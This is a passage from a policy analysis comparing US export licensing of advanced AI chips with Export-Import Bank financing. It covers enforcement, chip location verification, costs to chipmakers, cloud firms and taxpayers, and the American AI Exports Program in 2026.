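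A loan might even weaken Washington's position. If EXIM had lent Humain $1.5 billion, the US government would need Humain's data centres to earn enough to repay it. Refusing the next chip shipment or blocking an important customer would put that repayment at risk.

### A buyer that needs the money

Washington could require a licence and set security conditions for a company like the telecoms operator in a lower-income country that wants $100 million of servers and cannot borrow privately. But the threat of refusal means little to a company that can't afford the servers anyway.

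Meeting the conditions also costs money. If locks, cameras, access logs, and customer-screening software cost $5 million to install, a large cloud company would hardly notice, but the operator might cut corners or give up. A licence can require these measures but doesn't fund them, whereas a lender can add their cost to the loan. At 6.26% over five years, the $5 million would cost the operator about $1.2 million a year, including interest. The lender could also pay the security contractor first and release the money for the servers only after an inspector had seen the finished building.

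The loan is useful to this operator because no private bank will replace it. That also gives Washington a strong hold, since breaking the terms could force the operator to repay the entire outstanding balance without refinancing. Washington's influence here comes mainly from the loan, at least until the operator has repaid enough to attract other lenders, whereas in the Gulf it comes mainly from the licence.

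The bargain would still be hard to strike, because a Chinese state bank might offer $100 million at 3% without asking who rents the servers. If the operator breaks the terms, it may have nothing worth seizing except the servers.

### Who checks

BIS has export control staff in the Emirates who work with the local authorities to look for diversion. Counting chips is fairly easy. The 35,000 authorised for G42 in November 2025 would fill about 490 racks of 72, which one inspector could check in about eight hours at a minute per rack. It would be harder to know whether the racks were still there a month later, or who was using them, since looking at the racks would reveal little about their users.

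BIS therefore relies heavily on other people to detect violations. Sellers have to check their customers' customers, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information leads to, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If BIS imposed the maximum civil penalty of $120 million in the earlier example of 2,000 chips, the reward would be $12 million to $36 million. That could persuade a warehouse manager in Johor to report smuggling that would otherwise go unreported. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which would need staff. The bill still has to pass the House.

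Lenders get a data centre's accounts, bank statements and major contracts, so they can see who pays it, which a BIS inspector can't see from a site visit. If a Singaporean shell company provides 40% of the revenue, a careful loan officer will ask about it, but mainly to find out whether it will keep paying.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could also report its own position. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 8 milliseconds, it can be at most 800 kilometres away. Southern China is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but a smuggler can't make the signal faster. He could cheat by copying the secret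 key that identifies the chip, so that another machine in Kuala Lumpur answers for it. If he unplugs the chip, the missing reply is a warning sign.

This method would not have caught a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, since the chips are where they are supposed to be.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some safeguard on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Its supporters on the House committee on China described it as requiring location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The text passed by the Foreign Affairs Committee was less strict. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that chipmakers would not have to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, existing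 business practices could count as safeguards, and Commerce could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Commerce could choose among site inspections, statements by companies and location signals.

The committee's text called for "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an operator who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. If Commerce chose inspections, it could fix this by making the visits unannounced. Rehman also complains that the bill gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If Congress passes the bill this month, exporters could ship chips without a safeguard until December 2027.

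In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. The company did not answer the magazine's questions.

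Nvidia then more or less settled the matter itself by announcing at the end of November that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act was close to passing by then. In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version heading for a vote would have Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

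## Who gains and who pays under each instrument?

A chipmaker loses a sale when its export licence is refused, and taxpayers can lose money if a borrower defaults on a public loan. Both instruments also affect companies and governments that applied for neither. The table shows the usual direction of these effects.

| | Strict licensing | Public finance |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip designers** | Lose sales, and sometimes stock that nobody else wants | Gain sales if they have chips to spare |
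| **American cloud companies** | Gain an exemption in five countries, lose Chinese customers abroad | May face subsidised foreign rivals |
| **American chip buyers** | Face fewer rivals for chips | Face slightly more |
| **American taxpayers** | Pay for enforcement | Earn fees and cover defaults |
| **Foreign governments** | Lose some control over their data centres | Get cheaper equipment and a dollar debt |
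| **The agencies** | BIS gains power, and the blame when chips go astray | EXIM gains deals to show Congress |

### What Nvidia and AMD lost

The licence decision that cost Nvidia the most came in April 2025, when BIS began to require a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. The next month Nvidia told investors that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. It had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and AMD took charges of about $800 million. Each company's charge was roughly a tenth of its revenue for the quarter.

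The charges were so large because few buyers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip, although Nvidia later sold about $650 million of H20s to one. An ordinary chip is easier to sell elsewhere. If a chip sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000 to make, as in the earlier example, the cost of a refused licence depends on what the chipmaker can do with the chip.

| When BIS refuses the sale | Cost to the chipmaker, per chip |
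|---|---|
| Chips are sold out, and another buyer takes it | Close to nothing |
| Chips are plentiful, and the chipmaker has not made it yet | $20,000 of profit |
| The chipmaker has already made it, and nobody else wants it | $30,000 |

Losses calculated from the H200 licence records are probably much larger than those Nvidia actually suffered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the records' release on 19 November. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). At $30,000 each, the unapproved chips would have brought in about $76 billion.

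But Chinese customers could not have bought that many, because Beijing was letting in so few. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at 2.2% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, and less than 1% in the quarter before. Sales over the two quarters were therefore no more than $3.3 billion, or about 110,000 chips, an eighth of what BIS had approved for the two companies. In this case BIS's refusals probably cost Nvidia very little.

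Nvidia has also had no trouble selling elsewhere. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter, up 110%, or about $56 billion, from a year earlier. It expects total revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter, without counting any data-centre computing sales to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Nvidia does not seem short of money for research, though some opponents of export controls argue that lost sales leave American chipmakers with less to spend on it. It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter, almost twelve times its licensed sales to China.

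This could change if demand weakens. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that by the end of October, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion for parts and factory capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. While chips are scarce, those commitments help Nvidia serve its customers. In a slump, it would have to pay for parts it might not need, and a refused licence would cost it real money.

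Public finance matters much less to Nvidia. Everything EXIM approved in the 2025 fiscal year, for all industries, was worth about one week of Nvidia's current revenue. The smaller companies that supply cooling equipment or software to the same data centres have more to gain.

### Cloud companies and their customers

For a data-centre operator, the main cost of licensing is often the wait. Nvidia says the review of its H200 sales took more than half a year. Suppose the Malaysian company from the earlier example agrees a fixed price for its $500 million cluster and then waits six months for a licence. If chips lose 30% of their value a year, the cluster is worth about $82 million less when it arrives. Even the standard 90-day process would cost the company about $42 million, more than twice the $19 million it gained from the EXIM loan. The loss is smaller when a shortage keeps chip prices up,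 but the company still earns no revenue from the cluster while it waits.

The November 2026 rule adds paperwork, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest. This compliance work costs a small company almost as much as a large one. If an operator hires ten people at $150,000 each to check customers and file reports, the annual cost per chip is $750 with 2,000 chips and $7.50 with 200,000.

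Operators may also lose Chinese customers. If Chinese companies rent about 700,000 H100-equivalents abroad, the rough estimate given earlier, at $2 an hour each, they spend about $12 billion a year. Only part of that is at risk, since the rule does not cover data centres in the United States or customers below the threshold. American cloud companies can probably rent much of the capacity to others while computing power is scarce. An operator in Johor that built its business around Chinese customers may find that harder.

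American cloud companies have less reason to like public finance, because it can subsidise their foreign competitors. Delta Air Lines made a similar complaint in 2011, when it sued EXIM over guarantees that helped Air India buy Boeing aircraft, which Delta said would compete with its own flights. In 2013 a federal appeals court told EXIM to explain better how it had weighed the harm to American airlines. A Malaysian cloud company that buys Nvidia chips with an EXIM loan could similarly compete with Amazon or Microsoft in South-East Asia. The subsidy is only about 4% of the cluster's price, though, and the American companies can already borrow cheaply.

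American AI developers and cloud companies gain when BIS refuses sales to rival chip buyers. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to China are equivalent to at least a sixth of the AI computing power sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Americans would not otherwise have bought all of these chips, since the H200 is an older model and demand is greatest for the newest chips. But some of the memory and factory capacity needed to make that many H200s could probably have gone into better chips.

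### What EXIM costs the taxpayer

EXIM's supporters argue that it pays its own way. It charges interest and fees and sets money aside for losses, and it sent $675 million to the Treasury in the 2014 fiscal year. Its default rate was below 0.2% that year and about 1% in September 2025. Even 1% is low for a lender that is supposed to take risks private banks refuse.

A growing lender's default rate can be misleadingly low. The rate compares overdue payments with all outstanding finance, and a new loan adds to the outstanding total years before the borrower can miss many payments. If EXIM pays out its whole $10 billion loan for Project Vault, the minerals stockpile, and nothing else changes, the default rate falls from about 1% to 0.8%.

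EXIM's reserves, about $2.2 billion in September 2025, are a better guide to the losses it expects. Guarantees and insurance, on which EXIM pays only if a borrower or customer fails to, made up $19.4 billion of its exposure. Taxpayers would have to cover losses beyond the reserves, perhaps when a war or financial crisis made many borrowers default at once. In 2014, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that EXIM's largest programmes would save the government $14 billion over ten years under the official accounting method, but cost it $2 billion if the estimate included what a private lender would charge for the risk.

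In September 2026 GAO found that EXIM followed its own guidelines when it approved loan guarantees, but did not check properly whether applicants owed the federal government money. Applicants with certain overdue federal debts are generally ineligible. EXIM's policy requires a search for such debts before its board approves a deal, but not before its staff approve one, although the government's databases are free to use.

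Licensing costs taxpayers less than subsidised finance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, and the 25% charge on chips for China could have brought in up to $600 million from Nvidia's licensed sales in the October quarter alone.

### A bank for big exporters?

Critics have long called EXIM "the Bank of Boeing" because Boeing received about a third of its support before 2014. EXIM replies that most of its customers are small companies. Small businesses did account for almost 90% of its transactions in the 2014 fiscal year, but they received only about a quarter of the money.

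Large exporters get most of the money partly because aircraft and power plants cost far more than the goods small companies sell, but this does not address the complaint that large exporters can usually borrow without help.

EXIM's support is now concentrated in mining instead. Project Vault alone is larger than everything EXIM approved in fiscal year 2025. According to Fitzgerald, its first corporate participants were Glencore and Mercuria, two commodity traders based in Switzerland. EXIM also insured more than $2 billion of American gas exports to Egypt and, in a letter of intent, offered up to $6 billion for a gas project in Argentina.

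Loans for AI exports could easily become just as concentrated, since Nvidia dominates the market and a single cluster can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The foreign company receives the loan, but much of the money goes to the chipmaker. Insuring many small suppliers would spread the benefit more widely, but EXIM's staff would have to process far more applications for each dollar of exports.

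### What other governments gain and lose

A licence requirement shifts some of the work of controlling exports from Washington to other governments. The five newly added countries have a reason to tighten their own export controls, because BIS weighs these when it reviews applications, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia may benefit from this information, but it also stands to lose investment, jobs and tax revenue if Chinese customers leave. Its own cloud companies now need licences that their American competitors in Malaysia can avoid.

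Rich governments can benefit from public finance. In July 2026, EXIM agreed to a framework for up to $15 billion of long-term finance for companies owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, Fitzgerald reports. The fund also owns Humain, an AI company. The framework is not itself a loan, but if Humain borrowed under it, American taxpayers would bear a risk for one of the world's richest investors.

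Poorer countries are more likely both to need the loan and to suffer from it. Suppose an Egyptian data centre earns Egyptian pounds and owes EXIM $100 million. If the pound loses 30% of its value against the dollar, the debt grows by 43% in pounds. If the Egyptian government has guaranteed the debt, it may have to pay from its budget for chips that are already out of date.

### What EXIM and BIS are rewarded for

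EXIM has to support American jobs and persuade Congress to renew its charter. In July, a coalition of public and private interests asked Congress to renew it in a letter sent through the US Chamber of Commerce. EXIM therefore has good reason to make loans that support many American jobs, please influential exporters and get repaid. A loan that keeps Huawei out of a small, risky country may do none of these, even if it is the White House's top priority.

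EXIM also has some independence from the White House. Its charter forbids it to turn down energy projects solely because of their industry. Young (2026), who used to work at the bank, writes in *How the U.S. Export-Import Bank Can Finally Join the Fight* that this rule stopped the first Trump administration from cancelling renewable energy deals, and that EXIM later relied on it to keep financing some oil and gas projects despite President Biden's climate policy. The 2019 law that renewed the charter set a combined target of 20% for AI and nine other strategic sectors, so EXIM could meet the target without financing any chips.

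BIS exists to protect national security and does not depend on exporters for its survival. Its officials can expect questions from Congress if they approve chips that end up in a Chinese military laboratory, but they will mostly hear from lawyers if they take three months too long over a harmless application. These incentives should make BIS slow and cautious.

Yet for much of 2026, critics complained that BIS did too little. Citing unnamed sources, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted listing Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in Axios the same day that President Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November, but Commerce failed to carry it out.

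Both articles claimed that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in a White House meeting, which Commerce denied. But Bessent made much the same complaint in public. According to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, he said that the Treasury and the State and Defense departments had supported listing the company for months, and that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce listed Megaspeed ten days later.

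The dispute also shaped the November rule on remote access. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and security staff. Agencies rarely attribute their rules to others, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as evidence that the government was split on whether to issue this one. That fits the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), which reports that Bessent pushed for action for months and got it hours before he left for Asia with the President.

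BIS now has to interpret and enforce a rule that its leaders may not have wanted. Companies that want to change the rule are supposed to send comments to BIS, but some may reasonably wonder whether they should talk to the Treasury instead. The Treasury does not always want tighter controls, however. The week BIS released the rule, Bessent said sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

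### The value of knowing an official

Companies lobby officials who can give them something valuable, and a licence can be worth far more than a loan. In October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $600,000 more in mainland China than a year earlier. Anyone who could import one legally at the old price could have gained most of that difference, although Beijing's import limits caused part of the increase. An EXIM loan for a $300,000 server, on the terms of the Malaysian example, would be worth about $11,000 to the buyer.

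The clearest documented case is Jensen Huang's lobbying to sell the H200 to China, which President Trump allowed in December 2025. The chief executive of a smaller chipmaker would have found it harder to make the case to Trump in person, though lobbying is legal and Trump may simply have found Huang's argument convincing.

Under case-by-case review, outsiders can't easily tell why one buyer succeeds and another fails. Tencent got permission to buy all 150,000 chips it wanted, although the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025 as a company linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba, which was not on that list when Commerce approved its purchase, got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought. BIS may have had good reasons, such as the size of Alibaba's request or its plans for the chips, but it has not published them. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, questioned whether Commerce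 had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). BIS says its January rule added significant security requirements for applicants.

In a more serious allegation, The New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened. Two senior Democrats have told Lutnick to preserve his department's records on Nvidia, and he agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

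In 2015 a former EXIM loan officer pleaded guilty to taking more than $78,000 in bribes to help applicants get financing. Legal influence is harder to trace, because a large exporter with experienced staff will submit better applications than a small one even without favours.

EXIM's beneficiaries are easier to identify than those of export licences. The bank publishes data on the deals it approves, including exporters' names and the amounts, while licence applications are confidential by law. The public learned which Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s only because a committee chairman chose to release the records, six months after the last approvals they cover.

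## How does the United States use the two together?

The United States combines export licences and subsidised finance mainly through the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department selects packages of American AI technology, and the companies behind a selected package get priority when they apply for a BIS licence or an EXIM loan. Within the department, the International Trade Administration (ITA), which promotes exports, runs the programme, while BIS still decides on the licences.

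### From an order to a call for proposals

Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, gave Commerce 90 days to set up the programme. Commerce launched it on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Commerce then asked companies for comments and did not open applications until 1 April 2026.

Companies had to apply in groups. Under the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), a "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can sell a complete set of AI technology abroad. It did not need a buyer to apply. An American "anchor member" with no foreign parent leads each consortium, though other members can be foreign. The largest supplier of each part of the package must be a member, so a software company cannot offer servers unless its main hardware supplier joins.

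### What goes into a package

Commerce calls the packages "full-stack" because they must cover five layers of technology.

| Layer | Examples | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | Anyone outside China and other "countries of concern", with disclosure of any exceptions |
| 2. Data | Tools for collecting and labelling data | No company based in or controlled from a country of concern |
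| 3. AI models | Large general models or specialised ones | Companies at least 51% American-owned, with some room for open-weight models |
| 4. Security | Protection for models and systems | As for data |
| 5. Applications | Software for hospitals, schools or tax offices | As for data |

For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American parts, assembly and related services. The test depends on where the goods are made, so a chip designed in California and made in Taiwan counts only in part. If chips make up 60% of the hardware's value and everything else is American, about 18% of the chips' value must count as American for the package to reach 51%. If only half of everything else is American, the share required of the chips rises to about 52%, which would be hard to reach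 with chips made by TSMC in Taiwan.

But 51% is a target, so Commerce can accept a package that falls short of it or reject one that meets it.

The rules on models are stricter. A package may include a foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) if an American company installs and supports it. Chinese models are excluded even then, so no package can include DeepSeek's V4. But the rule binds only the sellers, so a buyer could still download V4 after the data centre opens.

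In exceptional cases a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI model, but only in a package for its own country. A French AI company could supply the model for a package sold in France, for example, but not in Morocco. Commerce calls such companies "National Champion Enterprises". The administration also plans to publish a separate, similarly named list of more than 25 "AI National Champions", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. That list may include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI and is meant to help American AI companies win foreign customers.

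### The national-interest test

Applications go first to ITA's National AI Center (now the National SI Center), which checks that they are complete. The Commerce Secretary then decides whether each package is in the national interest, in consultation with the departments of State, War (the Pentagon) and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He considers whether the package follows the programme's rules and advances the aims of the executive order, what risks it poses under the export controls, and how well it protects the buyer's systems from attack.

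Commerce uses no fixed scoring formula and does not limit the number of packages. It promised to designate every package it finds to be in the national interest, so applicants do not compete for places.

Applicants must also describe their foreign competitors in the countries they want to sell to. Commerce considers the case stronger if buyers there are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and if American help could change their decision. This is close to a test of additionality, but Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market, including one where customers would buy American technology anyway. And because a pre-set consortium need not have a buyer yet, no one can check at this stage whether the buyer could pay without help.

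### What designation gives

A designated package goes on what Commerce calls a "menu", which American officials offer to foreign governments and companies. The package's sellers can get introductions to foreign officials, priority in the review of export licences, and priority referral to agencies such as EXIM. Commerce promises only "one or more" of these, and only when officials think doing so would serve American interests.

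Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer, and the government may still support a rival consortium. The U.S. Department of Commerce's web page *AI Consortia* promises designated consortia "priority access to federal financing", but the call for proposals offers priority only in referrals, and each agency still applies its own lending standards.

The most concrete financing benefit is that EXIM's ExportSI scheme treats foreign-made content more generously in designated exports. A consortium selling servers that rely heavily on Taiwanese chips could gain more from this than from a quicker introduction to the bank.

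Applicants should get faster licence reviews because they tell Commerce in advance which products, destinations and possible users might raise export control problems. BIS still applies the same licensing policy to them as to anyone else.

### The order of steps in a chip deal

Imagine that a designated consortium wants to sell $150 million of Nvidia servers to an Indonesian telecoms company, which cannot borrow that much from private banks. The deal would go roughly like this:

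1. Commerce designates the consortium's package, before anyone has a buyer in mind.
2. The telecoms company chooses the package and settles the number of servers, the site and the expected users.
3. The American seller applies to BIS for a licence, because Indonesia is one of the five newly listed countries.
4. The telecoms company or its bank applies to EXIM, which can study the company's finances while BIS reviews the sale. EXIM also has to notify Congress, because the deal is above $100 million.
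5. BIS grants the licence. Only then can EXIM close the loan.
6. The loan pays for the servers, and the seller ships them.

If EXIM closed the loan first and BIS then refused the sale, the company could be left with a debt and an empty building. BIS would also have to decide knowing that another agency already had money at stake. The disadvantage for the buyer is that the part it needs most comes last.

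### Private banks also want the licence first

A private deal in Indonesia suggests how this order works in practice. In September 2026 Zankore, a company that the telecoms operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia chips. The interest rate is 3.3 percentage points above a standard dollar benchmark. Nvidia agreed to buy any unsold computing capacity, up to 100 megawatts, for six years, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*. That commitment would protect the lenders much as an EXIM guarantee would.

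The November rule requires a licence for Zankore's chips whoever its customers are. Banks had thought the loan was safe from the crackdown on Chinese remote access because all of Zankore's customers are American. They are now asking Zankore whether the chips can legally be shipped to the Asian data centre, and what happens if Washington delays, refuses or withdraws the licence, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny of Asia AI data center* (2026). Zankore has not yet drawn any of the money, and the lead banks cannot resume selling parts of the loan to other lenders until lawyers have obtained clearance from BIS.

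The delay has other causes besides the rule. The banks had hoped to finish selling the loan by the end of October, more than two weeks before Commerce made the rule public. Nvidia had also not settled the terms of its commitment, and Zankore had not approved the financial model that the lenders needed.

Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may start to require a US licence before borrowers can draw money to buy chips. Private lenders would then follow the same order as EXIM, licence first and money second. He added that a data-centre operator whose contract fails could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest. Some lenders may cancel a signed loan if the borrower cannot get a licence.

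Lenders have similar questions about a data centre planned in South Korea, which is not on the new list. The American company PaleBlueDot wants about $600 million from private lenders for the site, which would serve the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. The lenders want to know whether the site needs a licence because of that customer. A loan from EXIM would raise the same question.

### The record so far

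Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Commerce had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so the last decisions would have been due by about 19 September. It announced the first 33 packages on 16 November, eight weeks after that date, though some reviews may have started late because applications arrived incomplete.

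Nineteen companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, lead the 33 consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Several lead more than one. Commerce called this a first group, so some of the other 45 applications may still succeed. Applicants it turned down can revise their proposals and reapply.

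Some packages don't involve exporting chips. Salesforce, which sells business software, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud, as Stan describes. Cloud services count as hardware under the programme's rules, so a foreign ministry could perhaps buy the whole package without importing any chips. That sale would need little from BIS and probably no large loan.

As of early December, neither EXIM nor the DFC seems to have financed a chip sale by a designated consortium. The consortia had been designated only three weeks earlier, and a pre-set consortium may still have to find a buyer. The closest recorded case is EXIM's $66 million guarantee for a data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, but the data centre may not contain any advanced AI chips.

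Commerce said it would open a second route on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single foreign deal and supply only the layers the buyer wants. The selection process is the same as for the first route, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. The on-demand route suits a university that wants chips but already has its own software. It also weakens the original case for selling whole packages, which was to keep buyers from turning to China for the other layers.

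On-demand consortia may gain little time from their priority in licensing. If Commerce keeps to the timetable of the first round, a group that applied on 30 November would hear about its designation by about 16 February 2027. Under the ordinary 90-day limit, a seller who applied to BIS on the same day could have a licence by the end of February. Waiting for designation before applying for a licence makes sense only if the seller expects the ordinary review to overrun badly, as it did for Nvidia's H200 applications.

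### A tax threat four days later

Commerce announced the 33 packages on the same day it released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that tightened licensing. The rule adds work for consortia that sell to the five newly listed countries, but mostly spares American-owned data centres there.

At a White House news conference on 20 November, President Trump said that American companies could build data centres in other countries, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He said he had not yet told his own officials, and he did not explain how the tax would work or when it would start. He also said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland.

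| Owner of a data centre in Malaysia | Licence for advanced chips | Threatened tax |
|---|---|---|
| American company | Not needed, unless it serves large Chinese customers | Would apply |
| Malaysian company | Needed | Would not apply |

If both policies took effect, American companies would have a licensing advantage and a tax disadvantage in the same country. The tax might also increase demand for EXIM loans, because more of the data centres would have foreign owners, who are more likely than Microsoft to need help borrowing.

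Trump gave China as his reason, saying of data centres abroad that "China will take all of them", according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. But a tax on American companies would not stop a Malaysian operator from renting chips to Chinese customers, which is the main danger that the BIS rule addresses. Domestic politics may explain the threat better. Anger about data centres had helped the Democrats in the midterm elections, and Trump was urging American towns to accept the centres and make the developers pay. The Democrats also won control of Congress, which sets taxes, so a new tax would need their support unless it passed before January.

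Three days after the threat, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced its chip deal with Qatar and valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be more than twice what EXIM approved for all industries in the 2025 fiscal year, and the deal as announced includes no American public finance. Two-thirds of the chips are to go to American companies' data centres, so Commerce is encouraging those companies to operate in the Gulf while the President threatens to tax them for it.

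### El Salvador and Turkey

El Salvador has the clearest example so far of a project that might use the programme's financing. One of the 33 packages, the "American SI Consortium for El Salvador", is led by Dell and uses Nvidia technology. Its data and models would stay in the country. E&N's *El Salvador*, an article in a Central American business magazine, found no purchase contract and no working installation as of 19 November. The public description omits the package's computing power and intended users.

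The same article reports the consortium plans to add security and sector-specific applications later. Commerce's rules require a pre-set package to cover all five layers, so Commerce seems to have applied them leniently, or may have accepted a promise to supply the missing layers. It did say it would define the layers broadly.

In early December EXIM and the DFC were in talks about financing data centres in El Salvador, according to E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*, which relies on The Washington Sun, an American outlet. Stacy Herbert, who runs the country's National Bitcoin Office, said the state would own the data centre, that nobody could yet estimate the cost, and that construction should start in the first half of 2027 if the finance is approved. The plan includes geothermal power and solar panels made in Ohio.

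EXIM said it had neither approved nor committed any money. A DFC official confirmed discussions with partners in the project but said the DFC had not agreed to take part. Dell and Nvidia declined to comment. Only one outlet reported the story, but the agencies' statements are fairly reliable evidence that talks are happening and that no loan exists. In early December, the press also reported that one of the two agencies was considering support for a project in Turkey.

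El Salvador does not appear to need a licence for advanced chips, so whether the project goes ahead could depend on finance. If EXIM's charter lapses at the end of December, the DFC could still lend. The President threatened American companies with his tax, so state ownership might keep the project clear of it, but he also said that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries".

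## Should licences and finance be combined?

American export controls and loans increasingly apply to the same countries. The Institute for Progress's proposal *America's AI Exports Program* gives Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as examples of countries that should get public finance first, because American and Chinese firms are competing for influence there. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of them. Any chip sale there that Washington finances therefore needs a licence too, so the government mainly has to decide how closely to link the two decisions. Two agencies could decide separately, one could wait for the other, or a single office could make both decisions.

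### What a loan adds to a licence

*Export Controls and Export Promotion*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that Washington finance computing capacity abroad while enforcing strong security standards. Under a more specific plan from the America First Policy Institute, the Commerce Department would support only data centres whose operators check the identity of large customers and agree not to sell capacity to China. Chips in supported packages would also need location verification.

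BIS could impose these terms through a licence alone. A loan helps only if the buyer would otherwise refuse the terms or secretly break them. The Malaysian company's EXIM loan was worth only about $19 million, and a Chinese customer paying above-market rent could soon offer the company more than that. The case for adding a loan is stronger when no private bank will lend to the buyer, because refusing the terms would then mean losing the whole data centre.

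Each instrument also provides oversight that the other lacks. A lender sees who pays the data centre but stops monitoring once the borrower has repaid. In August 2026 GAO found that EXIM was not monitoring how foreign buyers used any dual-use exports, meaning goods with both military and civilian uses, because the borrowers had repaid all of those deals. Licence conditions can outlast the loan, but BIS does not routinely see a data centre's bank statements. This is a good reason to use both instruments on one buyer, which doesn't require one office to run them.

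### One file or one decision?

The America First Policy Institute would go further and tie licensing to the American AI Exports Program. In countries with a high risk of diversion, companies could export chips only through a full-stack consortium. Commerce had reportedly prepared a looser version by March 2026 but later withdrew it. Under that version, BIS would have licensed large shipments based on agreements between governments and the amount of computing power each user wanted.

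A single review could save time. If BIS takes 90 days and EXIM takes 120, the buyer waits 210 days when the reviews run one after the other and 120 days when they run at the same time. For the $500 million cluster, a 90-day wait costs about $42 million. But EXIM can already study the buyer during BIS's review, so most of the saving is available without combining the two.

A single office would also remove a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose 10 out of 100 deals are unsafe, and each reviewer catches 70% of the unsafe deals and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

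| Who decides | Unsafe deals approved (of 10) | Sound deals approved (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One office | 3 | 81 |
| Two agencies, both of which must agree | 1 | 73 |

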